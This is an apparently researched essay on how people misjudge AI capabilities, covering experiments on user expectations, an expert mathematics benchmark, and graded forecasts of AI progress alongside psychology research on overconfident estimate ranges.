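| Three easy errors are at least as bad as five hard ones, within a margin of 5 cents | Within the margin | Yes |
| One easy error is at least as bad as three hard ones, within the same margin | Narrowly missed | No |

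The fourth hypothesis held, but this is hardly evidence for projection, because two extra errors lowered bids for the tool by only two or three cents. A comparison of three easy errors with five hard ones would therefore pass a five-cent test even if difficulty made no difference.

The result for the second hypothesis doesn't rule out projection, either. The estimate is uncertain enough that errors on easy tasks could have had no extra effect, or as much extra effect as two more errors. People also rated, before and after the experiment, how useful they expected AI to be, and the change in their ratings did depend on whether the errors were on easy or hard tasks. Among people who rarely read or watch anything about AI, the bids depended on this too, but only after five errors, and Anthis and colleagues found this by looking through many subgroups.

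Average bids might also miss a real effect. The ten examples ran roughly from simple to complex or the other way round, which made the pattern of failures easy to see. Someone who noticed that the tool failed on simple diagrams and succeeded on complex ones could lower her bids for the simple ones and raise them for the complex ones without changing her average. Anthis and colleagues similarly suggest that people don't mind an AI that fails in unhuman ways as long as they can tell where it will fail. For example, people trust a calculator's arithmetic even though it can't hold a conversation.

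Dreyfuss and Raux's participants had only one example, so they had to infer the rest from what they knew about people. That could explain much of the difference between the two experiments' results, but so could the fact that participants stated a belief in one and bid money in the other.

Participants' bids changed little with the number of errors in the examples. When the tool's success rate in the examples fell from 90% to 50%, the value of a turn should have fallen by 20 cents, but bids fell by only 6 cents. In the bidding phase, participants had to write the instructions themselves, so part of their caution may have been about their own skill.

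### One ability or many

A person who knows a lot about art history may know nothing about video games, and most people allow for this when they judge each other. They seem to allow for it less when they judge an AI.

In *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (Kelly, Kumar and colleagues, 2023), 203 online workers answered 16 sets of 12 trivia questions about art history, video games, cities and mathematics. After each set, they estimated their own score and that of a partner, either another person or an AI. Two thirds of the workers then learned both true scores.

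Kelly and colleagues analyzed the estimates with item response theory, which test designers use to separate a pupil's ability from a question's difficulty. In its simplest form, the expected score depends on ability minus difficulty. They applied the theory to people's beliefs about their partner, comparing a version in which the partner had a single ability with one in which it had a separate ability for each of four topics. They also estimated how strongly people expected the four abilities to correlate.

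The version with separate abilities fit better for both human and AI partners, so people did notice some strengths and weaknesses. But they expected an AI's abilities to rise and fall together much more than a person's, even after feedback. For example, after the first round of results, people with a weak AI partner lowered their estimates for all four topics, although they had been underestimating the AI in mathematics and video games.

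Participants' estimates for each topic never reached the AI's true scores. By the last round they had seen the AI answer 36 questions on each topic, but their estimates were still bunched around its overall average score. Noisy scores justify some bunching, but they justify it equally for human partners, whose scores varied across topics in nearly the same way.

People also started out expecting more from an AI than from another person. Without feedback, they thought an AI would outscore them by 3.0 points out of 12, and that another person would outscore them by 0.8. After 15 rounds of feedback, they still rated a strong AI about 0.6 points higher than an equally strong person.

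To match the AI partner in this experiment to the human partners, the researchers chose a language model separately for each topic. The "AI" was therefore several models combined, with a human pattern of strengths and weaknesses. A single model might have performed more evenly across topics, so the participants' expectation may have been more accurate for AI in general than for the partner they had. Still, they were slow to give up that expectation when the scores they saw contradicted it.

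### Mathematicians who looked for the limit

Experts have more information to judge from than trivia players do. *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (Stump, Calvo Cortes et al., 2026) describes how 49 mathematicians tried to write research-level questions that would be hard for AI models. They worked in spring 2026, mostly at a three-day workshop in May. Each of the 100 questions had a known answer that was hard to guess and followed from published research.

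Before the mathematicians could submit a question, five current models tried it, and it went forward only if at most three of them got it right. Many of the mathematicians revised their questions after reading the models' replies. The organizers then tested the full set in four stages.

| Date in 2026 | Models and attempts | Solved by the best model | Not yet solved by any model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
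| May 13 | Ten models, one attempt each | 44 | 41 |
| May 22 | Three models, 20 attempts each | 75 | 16 |
| June 2 | Two models with longer reasoning, three attempts each | 88 | 2 |
| September 28 | Nine setups of newer models, one attempt each | 91 | 1 |

Christian Stump, who led the project, wrote on the forum Hacker News that he had expected 20 to 40 questions to be beyond every publicly available model. In June, only two were. He gave his estimate after seeing the results, and the contributors never recorded how likely they thought each question was to be solved, so nobody can calculate how well calibrated they were.

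Stump's range was roughly right for models given a single attempt, but far too high once the testers put more effort into eliciting the models' capabilities. The tests differed in the number of attempts, the time to reason and, for GPT-5.5 Pro, access to web search and the ability to run code. All of the May and June tests used models of the same generation, so new models don't explain most of the change in results.

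A single failure could easily have misled the contributors. When GPT-5.5 tried each question 20 times, it solved 27 questions every time, 25 never, and the other 48 on only some attempts. A mathematician who watched one attempt at any of those 48 could have concluded either that the model could solve the question or that it couldn't.

Some apparent failures were the mathematicians' errors. During the later rounds, the mathematicians corrected four of their answers, and GPT-5.5 Pro had already given the correct answer in three of those cases. An expert who trusts a wrong answer key will count a correct answer as evidence against the model.

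Even a sound observation about models can go out of date within months. In spring, the organizers switched off the models' ability to run code because the models had done worse with it in earlier trials, spending too much time on brute-force calculation. In September, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 68 questions without running code and 90 with it, although the second run also used a higher effort setting. The questions had been public since June, which may have helped the newer models a little.

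Another test from June could have left a different impression. *First Proof Second Batch* (2026) describes ten problems that came up in mathematicians' own research and includes referees' reports on the AI solutions. Castelvecchi (2026) reported that the best AI system scored 6 out of 10, under the headline *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test*. With only ten problems, that score is compatible with a true success rate from about 26% to 88%, so it barely conflicts with the Leipzig results. A reader who saw only the headline would probably have inferred more than the score supports.

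Experts can also infer too much from a model's successes. *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026) states that AI working alone can solve 90% of well-defined research problems in any branch of mathematics. It also lists 49 problems that were unsolved when mathematicians and physicists posed them. By autumn 2026, AI alone had solved five of them, and people working with AI had solved another five. These problems are probably harder than typical research problems, so this result doesn't refute the 90% figure, but success on questions with known answers can't establish it.

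The people who posed and refereed these open problems graded them by importance in advance. AI, alone or with human help, had solved 6 of the 22 "moderately interesting" problems, 2 of the 18 "solid results", 1 of the 6 "major advances" and 1 of the 3 "breakthroughs". These numbers are small, and important problems aren't always difficult. But anyone who saw the solved breakthrough first, and judged AI as they would a gifted student, would have expected most of the moderately interesting problems to be solved too, and 16 of them were still open.

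## Have forecasts of AI progress been too low or too high?

The mathematicians in Leipzig misjudged models they could try out on the spot. Forecasters have to estimate what models that don't exist yet will do months or years later. Enough of their target dates have passed to compare the forecasts with results. Most forecasts of test scores were too low, while among forecasts about money, work and public attention, some were too low and others too high.

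### Test scores

In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, 169 people answered questions about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. Some were experts in these fields and others were superforecasters, people who had been among the most accurate in forecasting tournaments, mostly on geopolitical questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 of 172 questions that had resolved. It gives the probabilities each group had assigned to four AI results that later occurred.

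| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions) | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

On average, a well-calibrated group gives a 50% probability to results at least as good as the actual ones, because the actual result is above its median forecast about as often as below. Both groups' averages were far lower. If the four questions were independent, a well-calibrated forecaster would have only about a 0.2% chance of being as surprised by the four results as the superforecasters were. But rapid improvement in language models drove all four results, so the actual probability is higher.

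The experts forecast AI progress more accurately than the superforecasters, but perhaps only because experts expect their own field to advance quickly. Experts also forecast faster progress than superforecasters on climate technology, where both groups were too optimistic. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, but the median forecasts were $4.50 from superforecasters and $3.50 from experts. Across all resolved questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

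Shorter-term forecasts by people who follow AI closely were much more accurate. For its 2025 survey, the website AI Digest recruited 421 forecasters, mainly through its newsletter and posts on X. Epoch AI compared their median forecasts for the end of 2025 with the actual results. Where the table gives two starting values, the second includes o3, a stronger OpenAI model whose scores came out while the survey was still open.

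| Question | Starting value | Median forecast | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RE-Bench (machine learning research; human experts = 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software issues) | 55%, then 72% | 88% | 81% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 73% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2%, then 24% | 40% | 41% |
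| OpenAI raises its cybersecurity risk level to medium | Low | 60% chance | Yes |
| OpenAI raises its model autonomy risk level to medium | Low | 65% chance | Yes |
| OpenAI raises its risk level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons to high | Medium | 30% chance | Yes |
| OpenAI raises its persuasion risk level to high | Medium | 40% chance | OpenAI dropped the category |
| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
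| Americans naming computers or technology as the top national problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

Of the five benchmark forecasts, two were almost exact, two were too low and one was too high. The FrontierMath forecast was close partly by luck, because errors in opposite directions cancelled out. The median forecast was about 30% below the final score among people who answered before o3's results, and about 10% above it among those who answered afterwards. The final score also came from a version of the test that was later found to be full of faulty problems. Without them, the models would probably have scored higher, making the forecast too low.

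The risk levels are harder to score. Epoch AI counts the 30% forecast for weapons as an underestimate, and many forecasters had doubted that models could give much help to people with little training. But a single outcome is weak evidence that a 30% forecast was too low. On the three questions that resolved, the median forecasts had an average Brier score of 0.26, about what someone would get by answering 50% every time. The outcomes are also OpenAI's own classifications, which depend on the company's caution as well as its models' capabilities.

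The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) has collected forecasts since June 2025 from 339 prominent computer scientists, economists, policy researchers and people working in industry (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*). Superforecasters and members of the public answer the same questions. Many of the questions run to 2030 or 2040, but events have already overtaken some of the answers. Benjamin Todd, a panelist himself, scored several of them in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). Two Forecasting Research Institute publications, *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* and *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), supply others.

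| Question | Median forecast | What has happened |
| --- | --- | --- |
| FrontierMath score by 2030 | Experts 75%, public 50% | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro Hard (difficult programming problems), 2026 | Experts 14% | 33% soon after the survey closed |
| Longest software task that AI completes 80% of the time, end of 2026 | Experts 3.4 hours, superforecasters 3.5, public 3 | 3.1 hours by May 8, 2026 |
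| Annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | Superforecasters $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |

The miss on FrontierMath looks larger than it was, because the faulty problems might have kept even an excellent model below 75% on the old version. But the forecasts were too low even on the old version. Todd, who was more bullish than most of the panel, predicted 32% for the end of 2026, and models reached about 40% a year earlier.

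The programming result is based on only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five, according to a reader's comment under the institute's report. A model with a true success rate of 14% would solve at least five about 5% of the time, and the chance is higher if several models are tested and only the best score counts. But by Todd's figures, the best score reached 53% before the end of 2025, which luck can't plausibly explain.

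The third question uses a measure from METR, a research group that tests AI systems. METR times skilled people on software tasks and finds the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. The panelists answered between April 20 and May 11, 2026. By May 8, a model had passed the public's forecast for the end of the year and come close to the experts' and superforecasters' forecasts. Superforecasters, the most pessimistic group in 2022, were by then the most optimistic about this measure. They expected AI to manage eight-hour tasks by 2028, while experts expected this by 2030 and the public by 2037.

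### A famous problem, 28 years early

Since 2016, the research project AI Impacts has surveyed researchers who publish at leading AI conferences and journals. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* gives the results of the December 2024 round. Todd reports that the researchers' median date for AI solving a long-standing mathematics problem, such as a Millennium Prize Problem, was about 2054. The Clay Mathematics Institute chose the seven Millennium Prize Problems in 2000 as the most important unsolved problems in mathematics. AI solved one of them, about the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow, in September 2026.

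The 28-year error is better evidence that the researchers underestimated progress than of how much they did, because their dates are inconsistent. A year earlier, according to VentureBeat, researchers had expected such a solution in 27 years, or about 2050, so their date for mathematics became roughly four years later. Over the same year, their median date for machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people became five years earlier, moving from 2047 to 2042. The 2024 medians therefore have machines surpassing people at everything 12 years before one solves a famous problem. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report on the survey, adds that when the organizers asked about the automation of all occupations instead, the median date was 2098. Most respondents were probably guessing, since their answers to two such similar questions differed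 by 56 years.

A median of 2054 also allows some chance of an early solution. LEAP's panelists gave probabilities, which are easier to judge. In LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), from August and September 2025, the median expert gave a 10% chance that AI would solve or substantially help solve a Millennium problem by 2027, and a 20% chance by 2030. Other groups gave similar answers. Todd gave 7% by the end of 2027, and later called this "woefully off". He had expected a wider gap between AI solving hard problems with known answers and AI having new ideas.

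One much earlier forecast did better. In 2020 the AI researcher Christian Szegedy noted that computers had surpassed people at chess in the 1990s and at Go in the 2010s, and concluded that they should surpass people at proving theorems by 2030. According to *Calabi-Yau at 50*, listeners took this for a joke because he had only two data points, and it now looks conservative. A single forecast that someone remembers because it came out well is weak evidence for simple extrapolation. The 2022 tournament offers better evidence. Over its 38 resolved questions, most of them not about AI, individual forecasters failed to beat an algorithm that continued the current trend. Even the median of all participants' forecasts didn't clearly beat it.

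### Forecasts that ran ahead of events

Company leaders and a few bold forecasters have instead overestimated progress. In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, published AI 2027, a detailed scenario in which AI takes over AI research and becomes far more capable than people during 2027. In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who co-wrote the scenario, compared its numerical predictions with what happened. They expressed each comparison as a pace, so if a change takes six months in the scenario and nine in reality, progress is at 67% of the scenario's pace.

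In February 2026 they put the overall pace at about 65%, and in July, with more data, at about 75%. By August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) gave a range of 70% to 90%. Part of the spread comes from how they combined the numbers. In the February grading, averaging over individual predictions instead of over categories would have given 75%.

The result for coding tasks depends even more on the method. The length of task that AI could complete was growing at 104% of the predicted pace when measured against the curve that the scenario's model implied, but at 66% when measured against the published curve, which contained an error. Progress on SWE-bench Verified was slower than in the scenario, where the score rises from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, while the best real score was 74.5%.

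The scenario also described what its authors thought most likely, which can differ from their median forecast. Suppose someone gives a 30% chance to a breakthrough in 2027 and spreads the other 70% thinly over the next 20 years. The most likely year is 2027, but the median is several years later. Lifland's median for an AI that outperforms human programmers was 2030, so he expected progress to be slower than in the scenario.

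By November 2026, AI's contribution to AI research had moved ahead of the AI 2027 scenario on one measure. METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in earlier years, and guessed that AI caused around 80% of the speed-up. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that this put AI's contribution five months ahead of the scenario. But METR wouldn't have been surprised by any speed-up between 1.3 and 3 times. At the low end, AI would be multiplying the speed of Anthropic's progress by only about 1.2, instead of 1.7. Outsiders also can't check the estimate properly. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted the most important evidence.

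Ramez Naam, in *The Real World vs the Graphs*, thinks such forecasts are much too high because they rest on benchmarks. In data from inside two AI companies, AI succeeded 80% of the time on tasks that would take a person about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. The OpenAI figure includes his allowance for unclear or impossible tasks. Extrapolating METR's measure of task length from the models' general benchmark scores gives roughly nine hours for OpenAI and six hours for Google, which are 33 and 41 times as long. The AI 2027 forecast was off by a factor of more than 100.

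Some of this gap arises because METR measures how long a task takes a generally skilled programmer, and someone who knows the field may need only a tenth of that time. Dividing the gap by ten still leaves AI at the two companies behind the benchmark extrapolation by a factor of three or four, and behind AI 2027 by a factor of ten or more. A factor of 33 would also be a delay of only 20 months if the length of real tasks doubled every four months. Naam replies that task length at OpenAI grew much more slowly than that between June and October 2026, so the gap is widening. Four months of data from one company is weak evidence of a trend, but it covers actual work, which the benchmarks don't.

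Naam's argument doesn't change the fact that the LEAP forecasts were too low, because the panelists were predicting results on METR's benchmark itself. But people who treated the benchmark's hours as hours of ordinary work overestimated AI's ability to do that work.

### Money, work and attention

People may underestimate how well AI will do on tests and overestimate how much effect it will have. Hanania makes a similar argument in *AI Is Looking More and More Like a Normal Technology*, saying that those who predicted rapid improvement were right but that the predicted transformation of the economy has not yet happened.

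Forecasts of public attention to AI were too high, at least by one survey measure. The AI Digest forecasters expected the share of Americans who named computers or technology as the country's top problem to rise to 2%, and it reached about 0.6%. The AI 2027 team also calls public attention its largest error, but suspects it chose a poor measure, since AI seems much more prominent than a year ago even if answers to that survey question haven't changed.

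Revenue forecasts, by contrast, have mostly been too low. The AI Digest forecasters expected $16 billion for three leading companies, and the result was $30.4 billion. One reason was an outdated starting figure. The survey's $4.7 billion relied on OpenAI's revenue in August 2024, and by December OpenAI and Anthropic together had about $6.4 billion. The median forecaster expected revenue to grow 3.4 times, which would have given about $22 billion from the later figure. The outdated figure therefore explains around 40% of the shortfall, and faster growth than expected explains the rest. Even AI 2027 projected only $38 billion a year for the largest AI company by September 2026, when Anthropic was at around $65 billion. Todd's forecast of $225 billion for the leading companies by the end of 2026 may be too high.

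AI companies can beat every sales forecast before national statistics change much. OpenAI and Anthropic had reached $100 billion a year in revenue by July 2026, which equals about a third of one percent of US output. According to Todd, most forecasters correctly expected no large effects on output or employment by now.

Most LEAP forecasters underestimated how much people would use AI at work by the end of 2025, but overestimated how fast that use would grow. They expected people to use AI in 4% of their work, and Todd gives the result as 5.7%. Murphy and colleagues had shown them a starting value of 2% for late 2024, so they were expecting use to double. Economists later revised the starting value to 4.1%, and by these figures use grew by 40%.

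The summary is accurate for public attention and for claims that AI would soon transform the economy, but not for revenue. It also isn't accurate for every benchmark, since both the AI Digest forecasters and AI 2027 predicted higher scores on SWE-bench Verified than models achieved.

### Why so many forecasts were too low

One of the two mistakes Todd says he made was often choosing a forecast halfway between the old trend and a newer, faster one. In early 2025, AI had been improving faster than before for about a year, and he didn't know whether this would last. The faster trend continued, so those forecasts were too low.

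LEAP's forecasts for task length were similarly cautious. When the survey opened on April 20, 2026, the record was 1.5 hours. The experts' median forecast for the end of December was 3.4 hours, which implies that the length would double about every seven months. Earlier in April, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) had estimated in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that it was doubling every 4 to 4.5 months, which would lead to a record of 5.5 to 6.4 hours by the same date.

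Expecting a fast trend to slow is often sensible. A footballer who scores in five matches running will probably score less often in the next five, because luck contributed to the streak. But if the change is real, forecasts that expect a slowdown will be too low, as with the averaging that Moore and Healy describe. A forecaster at Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, guessed too low for several models in a row. He writes in *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* that Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's Codex 5.2 were well above his expectations. He could attribute that to normal variation until Opus 4.6 exceeded his expectations again.

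Todd's other mistake was to think in percentage points about scores that grow exponentially. Suppose scores on a new benchmark double every four months. A model that scores 2% will reach 4% in four months, and one that scores 10% will reach 20%. A forecaster who sees the first rise as a gain of two points might expect the second model to reach only 12%.

A score can't keep doubling, since it can't exceed 100%. A more realistic version doubles the odds, meaning the number of problems solved for each one missed. At 2% the odds are 2 to 98, and doubling them to 4 to 98 gives a score of 3.9%. When the score is low, then, doubling the odds almost doubles the score. As the score nears 100%, each doubling adds fewer points.

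| Four-month periods | Adding 2 points | Doubling the score | Doubling the odds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| 1 | 4% | 4% | 4% |
| 2 | 6% | 8% | 8% |
| 3 | 8% | 16% | 14% |
| 4 | 10% | 32% | 25% |
| 5 | 12% | 64% | 40% |
| 6 | 14% | Impossible | 57% |
| 7 | 16% | Impossible | 72% |
| 8 | 18% | Impossible | 84% |

After one period, all three forecasters agree. After eight, the one who adds two points each time expects 18%, and the one who doubles the odds expects 84%. Gains slow as scores approach 100%, which may also help explain why forecasts for SWE-bench Verified were too high. The starting score was 72%. Doubling the odds from there gives 84%, so reaching the median forecast of 88% required the odds to more than double.

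Forecasters can know the shape of the curve without knowing how fast AI will move along it. During 2025, the odds on Cybench rose more than eightfold, while those on FrontierMath, counting from o3's score, roughly doubled. Many forecasters who guessed too low on Cybench hadn't extrapolated its trend and had written only that the tasks were hard. Others expected AI companies to avoid publishing high scores on a hacking test for fear of scrutiny. That reasoning was about the companies' behavior, so it could have been wrong even if the forecasters had judged the models perfectly.

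### Who makes the forecasts

Whether forecasts look too high or too low depends partly on whose forecasts are collected. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), a small website, tracks what it calls the loudest public predictions. Of the five that had settled by September 2026, one came true (gold at the mathematical olympiad) and four were too optimistic, including a prediction that AI would write 90% of code by 2025. Predictions of slow progress rarely attract as much attention, so a collection like this will contain few underestimates. Todd looked at a wider range of forecasts and found that company leaders were only slightly too optimistic. What they expected within six months usually took six to 18 months.

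Surveys have a different problem, because people choose whether to answer. AI Impacts sent 19,874 invitations for its 2024 survey and received 2,052 replies (about 10%), 1,580 of them usable. It invited people who had published at six leading venues in 2023. Researchers at the most advanced AI companies were probably underrepresented, because these companies publish less there than they used to. If those researchers expected faster progress, as their employers' leaders do, having too few of them made the median dates later. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* found that most groups had replied to the 2023 survey at similar rates. Such a check can compare known traits of those who replied and those who didn't, but not their opinions about AI.

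LEAP's organizers invited panelists for their prominence and included technical staff at leading AI companies. The panel's computer scientists, economists, industry professionals and policy researchers gave much the same forecasts, so a different mix of these professions would hardly have changed the medians.

The AI Digest forecasters, who were newsletter readers, were the least representative group. Half of them expected machines to outdo people at every task by 2030, 12 years before the researchers' median date. Those who gave earlier dates also tended to forecast higher benchmark scores, but they were about as accurate as the rest. In the survey for 2025, the group forecast a score of 40% on FrontierMath by the end of that year. Most LEAP panelists, answering months later, expected less than 32% by the end of 2026. A survey that attracts people who expect fast progress will do well when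 progress is unusually fast, but the same survey would have produced overestimates if progress had been slower.

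## Are the ranges people give for AI capabilities too narrow?

Median forecasts of AI progress were often too low, but researchers need ranges to tell whether forecasters knew how wrong they might be. Psychologists have asked people for ranges for ordinary quantities since the 1960s, and their results are the natural comparison.

### Ranges for ordinary quantities

Marc Alpert and Howard Raiffa asked students, mostly at Harvard Business School, to estimate quantities such as American egg production and the number of cars imported in a year (*A Progress Report on the Training of Probability Assessors*, written in 1969 and published in 1982). For each quantity, the students gave a range that they thought had a 1% chance of being too high and a 1% chance of being too low. The truth should have fallen outside these 98% ranges 2% of the time, but it did so more than 40% of the time. The students'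 50% ranges contained only about a third of the true values. Asking for "astonishingly" low and high values hardly helped. After seeing their results, the students answered a second set of questions, and their 98% ranges still missed about 20% of the time.

Sarah Lichtenstein, Baruch Fischhoff and Lawrence Phillips reviewed this research in *Calibration of Probabilities* (1982) and found that the ranges were too narrow in most studies. Weather forecasters were an exception. Their 75% temperature ranges missed about a quarter of the time, as they should. Unlike the students, they made the same kind of forecast every day and soon learned the result.

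In *Overconfidence in Interval Estimates* (2004), Jack Soll and Joshua Klayman asked people to give ranges for facts such as the year of the first hot-air balloon flight. Some ranges were only 40% as wide as they needed to be, given people's actual errors. If errors follow a bell curve, a range that narrow contains the right answer 49% of the time when it is meant to do so 90% of the time. People did much better when they gave the low end and the high end as answers to two separate questions than when they gave a range in one go.

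### Why the ranges are narrow

Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman proposed in 1974 that people give ranges that are too narrow because they start from a best guess and don't move far enough from it. If this anchoring were the main cause, having people write down their best guess first should narrow their ranges further. But when Richard Block and David Harper tested this in 1991, the people who wrote down a best guess first were less overconfident.

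Another explanation is that people recall only a few past cases. Suppose a forecaster remembers how much scores rose in a year on four earlier benchmarks, and uses the smallest and largest rises as her range. If the new benchmark is typical, the chance that its rise falls within that range is (n − 1)/(n + 1), where n is the number of cases she recalls. This is 60% for four cases, and she would need 19 to reach 90%. Cases that fit her best guess may also come to mind more easily, which would make her range even narrower.

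People may also prefer an informative answer to a safe one. Ilan Yaniv and Dean Foster showed people two guesses at the number of countries in the United Nations, which was then 159. Most preferred "140 to 150", which missed the true number, to "50 to 300", which included it. A forecaster who expects her readers to share this preference has a reason to give a narrow range even if she is less sure than it implies. Karl Halvor Teigen and Magne Jørgensen found evidence of such doubt in *When 90% Confidence Intervals Are 50% Certain* (2005). People asked how likely 90% ranges were to contain the truth sometimes said 50% or less. A narrow range is therefore weaker evidence of confidence than it seems.

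### How much of the effect is an artifact

People usually become more overconfident as questions get harder and are underconfident on easy ones, which psychologists call the hard-easy effect. According to Michael and colleagues, the simplest explanation is random error. Confidence is only a rough signal of accuracy, so difficulty changes it less than it changes accuracy. Suppose people's accuracy is 50% on a hard test, 70% on a medium one and 90% on an easy one, while their confidence is 60%, 70% and 80%. They are overconfident by ten percentage points on the hard test and underconfident by ten on the easy one, with no bias on average.

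Language models show the same effect. Michael and colleagues had models guess a person's age at death and state the chance that the guess was within a certain number of years. For a margin of one year, the models averaged 34% confidence, but the true chance, based on life tables, was under 10%. With wider margins, they became underconfident.

Random variation in the width of people's ranges can also lower their hit rate. If a forecaster's errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 points, she needs a range of about 16 points either side of her best guess to be right 90% of the time. If she instead gives 8 points half the time and 25 points the other half, her ranges have about the right width on average, but their hit rate is only 78%. The narrow ranges are right about 58% of the time, and the wide ones about 99%.

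The choice of questions can also make people look overconfident. Quiz writers like surprising facts, so a rule of thumb that works well in ordinary life fails unusually often in a quiz. Gerd Gigerenzer and colleagues argued in 1991 that this explains much of the overconfidence on questions with two possible answers. In 1999, Klayman, Soll and colleagues tested both objections with methods that separate real bias from random error. They found little general overconfidence on two-choice questions, and the amount no longer depended on difficulty, but people's ranges were still much too narrow.

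These objections are stronger for forecasts about AI, because researchers build benchmarks out of tasks that current models fail, and survey organizers pick benchmarks on which they expect scores to change. Their questions will therefore include more large jumps than a random sample of AI measurements would.

### A test that needs no results

In November 2024 the computer security researcher Nicholas Carlini published about 30 questions on the state of AI in 2027 and 2030 (Carlini, 2024, *You should forecast the future of AI*). Half asked for the probability of an event, and half asked for a range that the reader was 90% sure contained the answer. Three months later he concluded that his readers were overconfident, although none of the target dates had arrived (Carlini, 2025, *AI forecasting retrospective*).

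For one question, respondents gave a range for the share of human participants that the best AI system would have beaten in a well-known programming contest. Their ranges were so narrow and scattered that no possible result could have fallen within more than half of them, although anyone could have guaranteed a correct answer by giving a range of 0% to 100%.

For any set of ranges, the hit rate on a question is the share of ranges that contain the true value, so it can't be higher than the largest share that contains any single value. Suppose five people give 90% ranges for a test score of 30 to 50, 45 to 70, 60 to 80, 75 to 95, and 90 to 99. We only need to check the five low ends, because overlap can increase only where a new range begins. No value lies in more than two of the ranges, so at least three of the five people will miss.

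One question like this doesn't prove much, because well-calibrated people with different information could sometimes disagree that strongly if they missed less often on other questions. But their 90% ranges miss only 10% of the time on average, so in the long run half or more of the group can miss on at most 20% of the questions. Carlini reports that the overconfidence was consistent across all his questions, which is far above that limit.

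Part of the spread may simply come from readers understanding some questions differently. Someone who thinks of a school programming contest should give a different range from someone who thinks of a world final. The respondents were also readers of one researcher's website, who answered as many questions as they liked.

A group fails Carlini's test when its members' best guesses are spread much more widely than their stated uncertainty. If best guesses and individual uncertainty both follow bell curves of the same width, the middle value lies in 90% of the 90% ranges, and the group passes. The highest possible hit rate falls to 50% when the best guesses are spread about 2.4 times as widely as each person's own uncertainty. In the expert panel LEAP, Murphy and colleagues found that about half of the variation came from disagreement between people and about half from people's own uncertainty.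 Ranges like these would pass or nearly pass. But even a group that passes with a 90% hit rate reaches that rate only if the true value equals the group's average guess. If that average is off by one standard deviation, the hit rate drops to 74%.

A group can also pass the test by agreeing on the wrong answer. Its ranges overlap almost perfectly, and they all miss.

### Forecasters who agreed and were wrong

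In August 2021, the Berkeley researcher Jacob Steinhardt commissioned forecasts of the best AI scores on four benchmarks for each June from 2022 to 2025. Professional forecasters on the platform Hypermind competed for $5,000 per benchmark. They gave full probability distributions, so Steinhardt could check where each result fell in them (*AI forecasting one year in*, 2022).

| Benchmark | Central forecast for June 2022 | Result | Place in the predicted distribution |
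| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MATH (competition problems) | 12.7% | 50.3% | Far upper tail |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 57.1% | 68% | Far upper tail |
| Something Something v2 (recognizing actions in videos) | 73.0% | Somewhat higher | Upper tail, but plausible |
| Adversarial CIFAR-10 (recognizing images altered to fool a model) | 70.4% | Somewhat lower | Lower tail, but plausible |

All four results were some way from the centre of the forecast distributions, some above and some below, which suggests that the distributions were too narrow as well as too low. But part of the narrowness came from the website, Hypermind, which limited how wide a distribution could be. Eli Lifland, who took part, thought there was perhaps a 40% chance that his 90% range would have included the MMLU result without the limit. He didn't think it would have included the MATH result.

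Another group, the forecasting team Samotsvety, had no such limit. Steinhardt had paid them around $2,500 to predict the MATH score in 2026. The score of 50.3%, reached four years before that date, was at about the 75th percentile of their forecast.

The miss on MATH also depended on a single day. The score had been 6.9% in 2021, and Google's model Minerva raised it to 50.3% on the day the question closed. If Minerva had been released a day later, the 2022 results would not have included the miss. Scores on a hard benchmark can stay flat for a year and then rise sevenfold with one model, and forecasters who extend a smooth curve leave little room for a jump like this.

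### The second year

Steinhardt had expected AI experts to do even worse than the professionals. In 2021, he had found the forecast of over 50% on MATH by 2025 surprisingly high. In July 2022, he registered his own distributions for June 2023. He later compared them with others in *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023).

This time he did well. The MATH score of 69.6% fell at the 41st percentile of his distribution, and the MMLU score fell at the 66th. Over many questions, a well-calibrated forecaster's results should spread evenly across the percentiles. Two results near the middle could reflect good calibration or ranges that are too wide.

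The forecasting platform Metaculus did about as well as Steinhardt, or slightly better. Hypermind's forecasters improved on MATH, where their distribution was narrower than his and still contained the result. But they missed badly on MMLU for the second year running. Their median forecast for MMLU was 72.5%, although Steinhardt estimated that combining two methods published by then would have given 74.2%.

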